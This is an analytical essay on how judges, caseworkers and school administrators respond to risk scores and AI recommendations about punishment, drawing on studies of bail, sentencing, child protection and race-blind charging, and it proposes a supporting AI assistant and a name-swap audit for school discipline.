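Only 16% of people who scored 14 points avoided money bail, so this was an increase of almost 40%. Some judges may not have looked at the scores before the law required it. Albright estimated that judges had consulted them in about 80% of cases, which lowers the possible effect to between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Even people charged with minor crimes who had no risk factors became about 15 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Judges could tell that these people were low risk without a formula, so the recommendation must have done more than inform them.

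Albright thinks the recommendation changed who would get the blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can share the blame with the tool's designers if the tool recommended release, but bears it alone if the tool advised against it. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Assistant principals could have a similar incentive. If an AI assistant recommends suspension and an administrator calls the student's home instead, a parent whose child is hurt in that student's next fight may ask the administrator why she overruled the recommendation.

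Albright cites David Hausman's finding that releases from US immigration detention fell by 50% after the government removed release recommendations from its risk tool. The tool's underlying predictions changed at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain all of the fall.

### Equal advice and unequal overrides

Kentucky's recommendations also affected Black and white defendants differently. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar moderate-risk white defendants. This gap appeared only after the 2011 law, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article in the Kentucky Law Journal. Tom Simonite reported in *Algorithms Should've Made Courts More Fair. What Went Wrong?* (2019) that Black and white defendants were about equally likely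 to be released without money bail before the law. Afterwards, the rate rose to a little over 25% for Black defendants and more than 35% for white defendants.

Differences between places explain part of this. Judges in mostly white rural counties responded to the law more than judges in cities did, so white defendants across the state benefited more even where each judge treated everyone alike. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for differing regional trends. Albright's result for moderate-risk defendants is more troubling, because it persisted when she compared decisions by the same judges. However, she studied money bail rather than detention, and a person who gets money bail may still go home.

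A small example shows how equal advice can produce a gap. A tool recommends leniency for 60 of 100 people in each of two groups. Officials override that recommendation 10% of the time for the first group and 20% for the second. The number who receive leniency is:

*first group: 60 × 0.9 = 54*

*second group: 60 × 0.8 = 48*

An auditor who tested only the tool would find that it treated the groups equally, and the overall override rate would not show the gap either. Officials rejected 18 of 120 lenient recommendations, or 15%, which would meet the limit of 15 to 20% that the Casey Foundation's advisers suggested for detention forms. The gap is visible only if someone records each recommendation alongside the final decision and counts the overrides separately for each group.

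The extra overrides in the second group could still be justified. Perhaps more of those cases involved an injured victim who wasn't recorded in the tool's data. Researchers would have to compare similar cases to rule this out. Albright tried to do this, and other researchers did it when they found that Florida's juvenile courts went above the disposition matrix more often for Black young people.

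Forbidding overrides would close the gap in this example, but it would also make officials impose the tool's mistakes. If the tool itself recommended leniency unequally, nobody could correct it.

### Virginia judges and young defendants

Judges may depart from advice because their goals differ from those of its designers. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a worksheet with a risk score when they sentenced people for non-violent felonies such as theft and drug offences. The legislature hoped to divert a quarter of those who would otherwise go to prison or jail, so the worksheet recommended an alternative for anyone with a low enough score.

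Stevenson and Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to risk scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low scores. These changes roughly cancelled out, as they would if judges cut 100 sentences by six months each and added a year to 50 others. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report no detectable reduction in incarceration and no detectable gain in public safety. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

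Judges' treatment of young defendants explains much of this. Young people reoffend more, so youth added heavily to the score. Judges nevertheless kept giving young defendants leniency, as courts traditionally do, because they considered them less to blame. They were ignoring one of the most informative facts on the worksheet for predicting reoffending, but they were right to ignore it if punishment should depend on what people deserve. Counting overrides can't settle which view is correct. A school would face the same difficulty if its assistant recommended punishments to prevent repeat offences while its principal cared more about what the student deserved.

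In the abstract for Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI’s 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), Stevenson reported racial disparities both in the risk score and in how judges applied it.

Interviews and courtroom observation can help explain how officials use advice. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, found that judges in American bail hearings relied on risk scores when the scores helped them manage a heavy caseload or supported a decision, and set them aside in other cases. If a judge cites the score only when it matches her own view, the advice can look far more influential than it was.

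### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Kentucky and Virginia introduced their new systems for everyone at once, so researchers had to infer what would have happened without them. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran an experiment instead. Over 30 months between 2017 and 2019, a court employee numbered criminal cases in the order they arrived, which prosecutors couldn't manipulate, and the court provided a risk report only for even-numbered cases. The report came from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score the risks of missing court and committing a new crime, and to flag a risk of violence. A set of rules then converted the scores into a recommendation, such as release on a signature or cash bail, which the judge could accept, modify or ignore.

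In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases and found that the report had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. They saw hints that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, but it had little effect on racial differences.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the judge would have made better decisions by paying more attention to the recommendations. It counts a decision as an error if the judge required cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, or released someone on a signature who then missed court or committed a crime. The recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. Following the tool automatically would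 probably have made them worse, and the tool would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often on non-white defendants than on white ones. A language model tested in place of the judge also did worse than the judge.

So a judge who largely ignores advice may be behaving sensibly. That conclusion depends partly on estimates, because no case in Dane County was decided by the tool alone. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a second, later trial in Utah that provided data for comparing judges alone, judges with the PSA and the PSA alone.

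The trial may not predict how a permanent system would work. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), the 2020 analysis considered a single judge for simplicity, and the design of an experiment can change how people respond to advice. A judge who sees a report in every second case might keep the habit of deciding without one, but she might lose that habit after several years of seeing reports every day.

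### Malaysia's sentencing tool

Malaysia's tool, which recommends an actual sentence, began in the Borneo states of Sabah and Sarawak, where a state-owned company built it from past cases. A magistrates' court in Kota Kinabalu first used it in February 2020, to sentence a man with 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The tool recommended ten months in prison, but the magistrate gave him twelve to deter other offenders. In another case that day, the same magistrate followed the tool's recommendation of nine months, according to SoyaCincau (2020). A higher court later reduced the twelve-month sentence without explaining why.

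*As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (Chandran, 2022) reports that judges followed the tool in a third of the drug possession and rape cases that the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, analysed from the two states. This is the best available figure. Some judges gave lighter sentences than the tool recommended because of mitigating facts, and others gave heavier ones to deter crime.

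A rate of one third doesn't rule out anchoring, because officials who depart from a suggestion may still be influenced by it. The magistrate who gave twelve months might have given six, or eighteen, if the screen had not shown ten. In a 2021 assault case in Kuala Lumpur, the tool suggested a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit and the court imposed 1,800. Without knowing what the court would have imposed unaided, we can't tell whether the suggestion held the fine down.

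Less experienced officials may also be more likely to follow advice. Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer who challenged the tool as unconstitutional, told Chandran that it "acts like a senior judge" and that young magistrates might accept its recommendation without question. This is one lawyer's impression, but it fits the Maryland errors, which affected sentences only in types of case where judges may have been less confident.

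The Malaysian tool took account of employment, marital status, sex, age and nationality, according to GovInsider's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*. Minnesota's sentencing commission tells judges not to use the first three as reasons for departing from its grid. The company had removed race from the Malaysian tool, but a magistrate who followed the tool could still give a longer sentence to someone without a job. The chief judge of Sabah and Sarawak stressed that the recommendation was not binding and that judges could consider facts the tool left out.

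In July 2021 the courts began introducing a version of their AI sentencing tool in Peninsular Malaysia. It suggests a range of sentences based on past sentences from Sabah and Sarawak. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that courts in several states had begun using such tools as of July 2026. It also reports that judges received no mandatory or systematic training in AI and had disclosed using the tool in only a limited number of cases. In one of these cases, from 2025, a man challenged a ten-month sentence that matched the tool's recommendation. The High Court upheld the sentence because the magistrate had considered the relevant principles and facts.

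A judgment like that shows that the magistrate gave adequate reasons, but not whether the reasons came before the number. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) describes a study of judges' and magistrates' views, which may soon show more about what officials think of the tool. The government has delayed until early 2027 a bill that would require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026).

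### Experiments with judges, civil servants and the public

Invented cases let researchers control what court records can't. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (2020), Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave 340 American judges a description of a drug case. They varied whether the defendant came from a relatively poor or a relatively affluent background, and whether the judge also saw a risk assessment. These are the shares of judges who chose to lock the defendant up:

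| Defendant | No risk assessment | With risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively affluent | 60% | 44% |
| Relatively poor | 46% | 61% |

Judges were easier on the poor defendant than on the other man until they saw the risk assessment, which made them harder on him, although the information was the same for both men. The researchers suggest that judges may see poverty both as a reason to blame someone less and as a sign of danger, and that a risk assessment draws their attention to danger. If so, advice can change a decision by changing the question an official is trying to answer. The judges made these choices on paper, with no defendant present, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in court.

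Members of the public also respond to scores unevenly. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict whether real defendants would miss court or be arrested again. Participants who saw a risk score made better predictions than those who didn't, but worse ones than the score alone. They also couldn't judge how accurate they or the tool had been. The score pushed their estimates up about a quarter more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. People who have never sentenced anyone are a poor substitute for judges in a study, though they may be more like newly appointed deans.

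The evidence from Dutch officials is more reassuring. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in which people made decisions about teachers' employment after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance. Other information in the file gave them reason to doubt the prediction. Participants were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias in that sense, though the comparison can't rule out that participants trusted both too much.

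In the second experiment, with 904 members of the public, participants followed a negative prediction more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. They did the same with advice from a human expert. The pattern disappeared in the third experiment, which repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants. The researchers think a recent scandal may explain the difference. Dutch tax officials had used an algorithm that contributed to false accusations of benefit fraud against thousands of families, many of them from ethnic minorities, and the scandal had helped to bring down the government. This gave civil servants an unusually vivid warning about biased advice. Nobody knows how long the effect of that warning lasts, or whether a training session could have had the same effect.

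### Advice that comes with reasons

A language model can explain why two days' suspension is proportionate, whereas a risk score is only a number or a label. The explanation might make an official more trusting or give her reasoning to check. Experiments in which judges, teachers or caseworkers receive a model's advice about a real or invented penalty still seem to be very rare, so the closest evidence comes from other kinds of decision.

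In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested 308 people on hard factual questions. Participants relied more on a model's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. They were better at rejecting wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the answer was no more accurate.

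Professionals trained to use AI can also be misled by its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All the doctors had completed a course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers deliberately put mistakes into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

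Unlike in most of the court studies, the researchers in this experiment knew which advice was wrong and assigned it at random. However, the experiment included only 44 doctors, and newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. This improvement might reduce the harm but make the remaining errors harder to catch, because people have less reason to keep checking an assistant that is nearly always right.

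Reasons could still be useful if they state facts that the official can verify. Suppose the assistant recommends a two-day suspension "because the student gave no explanation for using the phone". An assistant principal who has just heard about the hospital will see that the recommendation rests on a false premise, which she couldn't tell from "two days" alone. But if she hasn't yet spoken to the student, the reason will look like a finding of fact, and it may end up in the suspension letter.

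### Overrides that corrected the tool

Governments and companies often answer worries about automated advice by promising a "human in the loop", meaning that a person makes or approves the final decision. The best evidence that this can work comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, a tool has used government records to give the worker a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that the child will later be removed from home.

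For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to display wrong scores in some cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The workers had not realised that the software was faulty, but they had heard the caller's account and could look through the family's records, so a score that didn't fit the case stood out.

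Workers there also seem to have reduced a racial gap. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues estimated that if the county had followed the tool automatically, its investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The gap in the workers' actual decisions was 9 points. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for factors the tool couldn't include. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the individual decisions were better, since a worker could narrow it by missing children who needed help. The result is the opposite of what Albright found in Kentucky, but similar to Mitchell's finding that Florida judges narrowed racial disparities by departing from a scoresheet.

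The two settings differ in ways that could plausibly explain this. The call workers had information the tool lacked, and somebody reviewed some of their overrides. Kentucky's judges often set bail in a short phone call with a court officer within a day of the arrest, and the law let them depart from the recommendation if they gave a brief reason. No study has varied time, information and review separately to find out which matters.

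Having a person approve each decision therefore guarantees very little by itself. The Maryland judges and those in the experiment by Skeem and colleagues were all free to reject the advice. Laws that require human review, which a later section covers, mostly concern whether a person could change the outcome.

A school would have some of Allegheny's advantages if the assistant principal talked to the student and the teacher before reading any advice. She would then know things that aren't in the referral and could notice when the recommendation didn't fit the case. If she read "two days' suspension" before those conversations, she would have little to check it against.

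## Assistants that support a decision without choosing the penalty

A school could avoid part of this problem by using an assistant that never names a penalty. It would find the rule, ask what the student said and draft the letter, but the assistant principal would choose the response. No published experiment seems to have tested such an assistant in school discipline, but researchers have tested several of its parts on other groups, including prosecutors, radiologists and online shoppers.

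### Two assistants for the phone case

Suppose the assistant principal pastes the teacher's referral into two assistants with different designs. The recommending assistant suggests two days' suspension because the student defied an instruction, swore at a teacher and has an earlier referral. It also offers to write the letter.

The supporting assistant first asks for what the referral leaves out: whether anyone has heard the student's account, why the student needed the phone, and what the earlier referral was for. The assistant principal talks to the student, learns about the parent in hospital and types that in. The assistant then quotes the code's entries for defiance and abusive language and notes that both could apply. It lists every response the code permits, in the code's order, from a call home to three days out of school. It also suggests alternatives to punishment, such as letting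 the student get messages through the school office. The assistant principal chooses one response and writes a sentence on why a milder one wouldn't be enough. The assistant drafts the letter only after she has done this.

A vendor could describe either product as decision support. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) favours AI that supports decisions over AI that makes them, but even an assistant that recommends a two-day penalty fits the first description if an administrator signs the letter.

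The supporting assistant follows Davis's idea of structured discretion fairly closely. This table shows how each part could work, along with two safeguards from other fields:

| Measure | What the assistant does | Tested with language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated factors | Asks for the facts the code treats as relevant and for the student's account | In other professional work, not in discipline |
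| Permitted range | Quotes the rule or penalty chart and lists every allowed response | Proposed only |
| Required reasons | Asks for a reason before drafting the letter | Proposed only |
| Comparison cases | Shows similar earlier cases and their outcomes | Proposed only for school discipline |
| Review | Logs decisions and helps staff look for patterns | Partly, in reports on past prison sentences |
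| Race cues removed | Strips names and other clues from the referral | Yes for the redaction, but its effect on decisions is unknown |
| View recorded first | Asks what the official would do before showing anything | A little, but mostly with other kinds of AI |

Giving the model the penalty chart is probably the easiest of these measures. Without it, the model may rely on what its training text suggests schools usually do. Nobody seems to have measured whether the chart makes a model's advice, or administrators' decisions, more consistent. A chart that counts earlier referrals would still pass on any bias in those referrals.

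Showing an official similar past cases is riskier. Suppose the AI assistant finds ten earlier students who swore at a teacher in a dispute over a phone, and the school suspended eight of them. This might show the assistant principal that her planned penalty is unusually harsh or lenient. But "eight out of ten" is close to a recommendation, and it encourages her to keep suspending students even if the school was too quick to do so before. She would learn more from reading why the school treated the other two differently.

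*ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), a study of negotiators preparing with a language model, describes a trade-off in how much the assistant should do on its own. A model that fills in the whole analysis may cover more issues, but users then spend their effort reading its answer. Working step by step lets users choose which questions to pursue, though they may leave some unanswered. A school could make the question about the student's account of what happened compulsory and the rest optional.

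Questions may not help much if the assistant also gives an answer. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflective questions led people to think more critically about an AI's suggestions, but they still tended to follow wrong ones. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that tutors and online workers making decisions about tutoring did worse with a wrong suggestion than with none. This partly supports leaving the penalty out, although officials would then also miss suggestions that are right.

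### How the supporting assistant can still steer

A one-day suspension may look lenient if the assistant's list of options starts with a three-day suspension, and harsh if it starts with a call home. No order is neutral, but the district can at least require the same order in every case, so that the assistant doesn't put suspension first for some students and last for others.

The summary of the incident probably matters more. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 Americans some Amazon products, each with an AI summary of customer reviews and a few of the reviews. Some people read the summary first and others the reviews, and everyone rated the product on a five-point scale after each. The researchers estimated that a negative summary moved ratings by about 1.5 points when people read it first and 0.6 when they read it second, while a positive summary moved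 them by only 0.3 and 0.15. People may have liked the products to begin with, which would leave ratings more room to fall. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. Participants said the reviews were more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes affected them more.

Buying a camera is very different from suspending a student. But a summary of a referral is nearly always negative, and an AI assistant will usually show the summary first. The school could reduce this risk by having the assistant principal read the full referral and the student's full account before seeing any summary.

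The wording of a summary can also favour one group. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, made male and female versions of 617 real care records from London and had models summarise both. Summaries by Google's Gemma emphasised men's health problems more and played down women's needs more often. Those by Meta's Llama 3 showed no such differences. Both were small models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that two models can differ on the same task. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, compared news summaries by 27 models with human ones and found that the models' summaries often framed the story more strongly through emphasis and omission. In a discipline case, a summary might mention "one earlier referral" and omit that it was for lateness.

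People don't always act on advice that impresses them, though. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people make a donation decision after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or without advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, yet donations were much the same in all three groups. But people may have firmer views about their own charitable giving than an administrator has about an unfamiliar incident, so we can't safely infer that summaries of referrals are harmless.

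### Removing names and other clues to race

The supporting assistant could remove the student's name and other clues to race before the model reads the referral. Prosecutors already do something similar, called race-blind charging. Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues tested it in a large American district attorney's office (*Blind Justice*, 2021). Their program replaced names, places, descriptions of hair and eyes, and mentions of race with labels such as "[Victim 1]". A prosecutor read the redacted report and recorded whether to charge the suspect. A day or two later, the same prosecutor read the full file, made the final decision and had to explain any change from the first decision.

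The redaction hid many clues to a suspect's race, but not all of them. One of the researchers read pairs of redacted reports, of which exactly one involved a Black suspect, and identified the right one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the equivalent measure, a statistical model given only the alleged crime scored 63%, and one given the redacted report scored 75%, so the text still contained clues that the researcher missed. With the full file except race itself, the score was 92%.

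Prosecutors charged 57% of the suspects whose cases had a race-blind review and 52% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the cases, the researchers found no significant effect of race-blind review, overall or by race. There was little sign of racial bias in the office's charging before the pilot, so there may have been almost no bias to remove. With only about 400 redacted cases, the pilot may also have been too small to detect a moderate effect.

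The prosecutors' first and final decisions differed more than one might expect:

| First decision, from the redacted report | Finally charged | Finally dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | 187 | 95 |
| Dismiss | 49 | 85 |

They changed their minds in 144 of 416 cases (35%) and were stricter at first, favouring charges in 68% of cases. They may have expected the full file to contain more evidence, or chosen "charge" when unsure. The researchers also suggest that hiding personal details made suspects seem less human. If so, redacting school referrals might make punishments more even but also harsher.

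California now requires prosecutors to use race-blind charging. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) evaluated their own redaction program, bc2, which runs on GPT-4.1. Prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. In a test on 1,067 police narratives, 3.3% still contained a name, a mention of race or a physical description that bc2 should have removed. The figure was 6.7% when locations were included, down from 30% before the researchers fixed errors that the test had revealed. They used the same narratives to find the errors and to measure the improvement, so bc2 may do somewhat worse on new ones.

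Perfect redaction would still leave clues. The researchers estimated how well a statistical model could tell which of two arrested people from the same county was non-white:

| Information available | Correct ranking |
|---|---|
| Full narrative | 82% |
| After removing what California requires | 70% |
| After also removing locations and more physical details, as bc2 does | 63% |
| Basic facts such as the alleged offence | 53% |

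A prosecutor who follows the law exactly could still often guess what the redaction was meant to hide. By September 2026, Walia and colleagues had finished a randomised trial of redaction's effect on charging but had not published the results. A language model can do the redaction well, but we don't yet know whether redaction makes decisions fairer.

Blinding the assistant principal would be hard, since she probably knows the student and needs to talk to them. Blinding the model or a district official who reviews suspensions would be easier. The program would have to remove the hospital's name but keep the fact that a parent was in the hospital. It also couldn't correct a slant in how teachers describe different students. *Contagious Discrimination* (Lu and Mungan, 2026) makes a similar point about courts, where bias from policing and charging can persist despite race-blind courtroom rules.

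### Recording a view before seeing advice

An assistant principal who writes down a provisional decision, such as "call home", before reading any advice can compare the two. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this order in radiology in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Participants who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording the answer didn't make the task take longer.

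Having people decide before they see the AI's advice seems to make them rely on it less without making them better at judging it. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites research in which experts who decided first made less use of an AI even though it was more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which included language-model support, people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's, even after the researchers accounted for which answers were correct. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis, which covered only 27 people.

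This is a serious drawback in discipline, because writing down a first view that reflects a stereotype about the student may make an administrator defend it. The technique also doesn't always reduce reliance on AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that in simple tasks, making people commit to a judgment first, or otherwise interrupting quick acceptance, works better than explanations. But it also cites a 373-person experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced.

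A written first view also makes a log of decisions informative. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if someone's first decision already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether they relied on it. A useful log would therefore contain the first view, everything the assistant showed, the final decision and a reason for any change. If the assistant recommended penalties, the district could also count how often officials overrode it for each group of students. The supporting assistant makes no recommendation, so reviewers would look at changes from the first view and departures from the penalty chart.

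Prosecutors in Yolo County, California, keep a log of this kind for race-blind charging. In Route Fifty's *County DA pilots race-blind charging algorithm* (2021), the district attorney said there was no sign of prosecutors changing their decisions after learning a suspect's race. He gave no figures, and he was describing his own office. No one seems to have tested whether a log makes decisions fairer, with or without language models. A log would be less useful if staff could enter "other" as the reason, as Maryland's intake officers often did.

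### Looking for unequal treatment in past decisions

A district could also keep models out of individual cases and use them to study decisions that staff have already made. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 has created demand for this kind of analysis by letting defendants challenge charges and sentences with statistical evidence of racial disparity. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes Redo.io, a free platform that Komarla founded to help lawyers find such evidence in 95,000 prison records.

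A lawyer chooses a group of similar cases, such as robberies with a gun in one county. Ordinary software compares how often people of different races got a particular sentence, and a language model, GPT-5-mini, turns the results into a report. Komarla divided the work this way because language models make too many statistical mistakes. In one benchmark she cites, they answered 58% of questions correctly and often miscalculated p-values, the usual measure of whether a result could be chance.

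People with training in statistics scored 30 of the reports at 0.76 out of 1 on average. GPT-5-mini also scored them and gave an average of 0.71. The reports were weakest on sample size, where the human scores were around 0.6. They often gave the number of people in each group without explaining what a small number meant for the result. In one comparison, the odds of a drug sentence for Black people were 0.48 times those for white people, but the plausible range ran from 0.09 to 2.38. A lawyer who noticed only the 0.48 would miss that the comparison doesn't show which group had higher odds.

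The reports also had some trouble reconciling different statistics. Suppose a school suspends 30 of 100 referred Black students and 20 of 100 referred white students:

*relative risk = (30 ÷ 100) ÷ (20 ÷ 100) = 1.5*

*odds ratio = (30 × 80) ÷ (70 × 20) = 1.71*

Both figures are correct, but Black students are 50% more likely to be suspended in this example, not 71%. A superintendent who read the wrong explanation could easily overstate the gap.

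Both the human and machine judges gave GPT-5-mini perfect scores for attributing disparities to systemic factors instead of inherent criminality, but the prompt had told it to do this. That instruction prevents a racist explanation without establishing what caused the disparities. A district should call a disparity unexplained until someone has compared the cases behind it. Courts seem to want those comparisons too. Komarla reports that trial judges had ruled on the merits of only three statistical claims after a full hearing. They rejected two, objecting to the expert's method and to the lack of examples of people charged differently for similar conduct.

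The records are also incomplete. Redo.io has no data on people who avoided prison, and a school has none on misbehaviour that teachers ignored. A model can help staff find schools or offences with unusual gaps, but they can't use it to find out how students behaved.

### An audit a district could run

A district could run a counterfactual audit of students' names before it buys an assistant and again whenever the vendor changes the model. Staff would collect real referrals from many schools, remove identifying details and vary the name. They should use several names for each group, in case one has associations of its own, and also vary the order of the facts. In *On Psychology of AI* (2025), when ChatGPT chose between identical candidates, it picked the one whose good qualities came first 65.5% of the time and the one whose bad qualities came first 31% of the time.

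The district should choose which outcomes to measure before seeing any answers. Otherwise, staff could search through dozens of comparisons until one looked significant or reassuring. For the recommending assistant, the main outcome could be how often it recommends an out-of-school suspension. For the supporting assistant, it could be whether the assistant asks for the student's account, or how negative its summary is. If software scores the answers, staff need to test the software too. Rickman had to discard one program for measuring tone because it gave different scores to male and female versions of the same text.

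Suppose the assistant really recommends suspension in 45% of cases under names like DeShawn and 40% under names like Connor. The district wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap (80% power), with a 5% chance of a false alarm if no gap exists. With separate referrals for each group of names, the number it needs per group is:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ (0.45 − 0.40)² ≈ 1,530*

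The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle part measures how much the answers vary by chance. The last part is the square of the gap, so a gap half as large would need about four times as many cases.

These must be 1,530 independent cases, or about 3,060 in all. Asking about one referral 1,530 times would give a precise result for that referral but almost no information about the others. Repeated answers are still useful for showing how much of the variation is random.

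Pairing can reduce the number. If staff run each referral under both names, the facts are the same in each pair, so a serious fight no longer makes one group look worse by chance. Suppose the results are:

| | Suspension for Connor | No suspension for Connor |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension for DeShawn | 35% | 10% |
| No suspension for DeShawn | 5% | 50% |

The rates are still 45% and 40%, but only the 15% of pairs with different answers provide evidence about the gap. The district would now need about 470 referrals, each run under both names. How much pairing reduces that number depends on how often the two answers agree. If they were no more alike than answers about unrelated cases, they would differ in 49% of pairs, and the district would need about 1,530 referrals.

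An average can also hide biases that point in opposite directions. If the assistant recommended suspending only DeShawn in 10% of pairs and only Connor in another 10%, the overall rates would be equal. To check whether the names caused the differences, staff could run the same referral twice under the same name. If the answers differed in only 5% of those pairs, compared with 20% when the names differed, the names would probably be affecting individual students. The district should also compare offences separately, since the assistant might be harsher to DeShawn for defiance and to Connor for fighting. To detect a five-point gap within each of four offences, it would need the full number of cases for each offence.

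Testing what administrators do with the assistant would take far more cases than these tests of the assistant itself. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2023), the registration for a randomised trial of race-blind charging, lists a planned sample of 49,000 cases. That sample would give the trial about an 81% chance of detecting the effect if race-blind review removed nine tenths of a 2.75-point gap in charging. A district could also assign referrals at random to the recommending assistant, the supporting assistant or neither. Few districts have enough referrals to detect such a small change, so most would have to pool their cases with other districts or accept detecting only a large change.

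## Law and policy on automated advice about punishment

American and European laws rarely forbid officials to ask an AI assistant to recommend a penalty. Legislators and judges wrote most of the relevant rules for other purposes, such as ensuring that a suspended student gets a hearing. Many specify who must decide but not what that person may read first. The clearest bans come from individual courts and one AI company's terms of use.

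### A hearing before a suspension

In 1971 an Ohio high school suspended Dwight Lopez after a disturbance in the lunchroom. He said he had been a bystander, but nobody at the school had asked for his side. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that before a public school suspends a student for up to ten days, it must tell the student what the accusation is and, if the student denies it, explain its evidence and listen to the student's account. This can happen in a conversation minutes after the incident, without a lawyer or witnesses. If a student is dangerous, the school can remove them first and hold the hearing soon afterwards.

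*Goss* does not restrict punishment recommendations. The assistant principal in the phone case could ask an AI assistant for a recommendation, be told two days' suspension, listen to the student and then impose it. The student might argue that the assistant principal had decided before the conversation. That would be hard to prove in most cases, but a suspension letter that the AI assistant drafted an hour earlier would be unusually good evidence.

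### Students with disabilities

The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act sets stricter conditions. If the student with the phone has a disability and has already missed nine days through suspension this year, two more days would bring the total to 11. Once the total passes 10, the school has to decide whether the removals form a pattern, based on how similar the incidents were, how long each removal lasted and how close together the removals were.

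If the removals form a pattern, or if a single removal lasts more than ten school days, the school district, the parents and relevant members of the team that wrote the student's education plan must review the case within ten school days. They decide whether the disability caused the conduct or had a "direct and substantial relationship" to it, and whether the conduct resulted directly from the school's failure to follow the plan. If either is true, the student normally returns to class, and the team writes a behaviour plan or revises the existing one. In cases involving weapons, drugs or serious injury, the school can move the student elsewhere for up to 45 school days whatever the reviewers decide. Parents can appeal.

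The group could ask an AI assistant for its opinion but would still have to review the student's file, teachers' observations and any information from the parents. If an assistant recommends a two-day suspension without knowing that the student has already been suspended for nine days, the school could skip the review by accident. An assistant that only counted the days and warned the assistant principal would be more useful here.

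### Risk scores and recommendations in American courts

Eric Loomis challenged his six-year sentence because he couldn't check how COMPAS had calculated his risk, as the formula was a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges see such scores but restricted their use. Judges can't use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. The report containing the score must warn the judge that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders.

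These conditions are hard to enforce. Loomis's judge mentioned the score at sentencing, but the supreme court accepted his statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. Given the evidence on anchoring, judges may sincerely believe this and be wrong.

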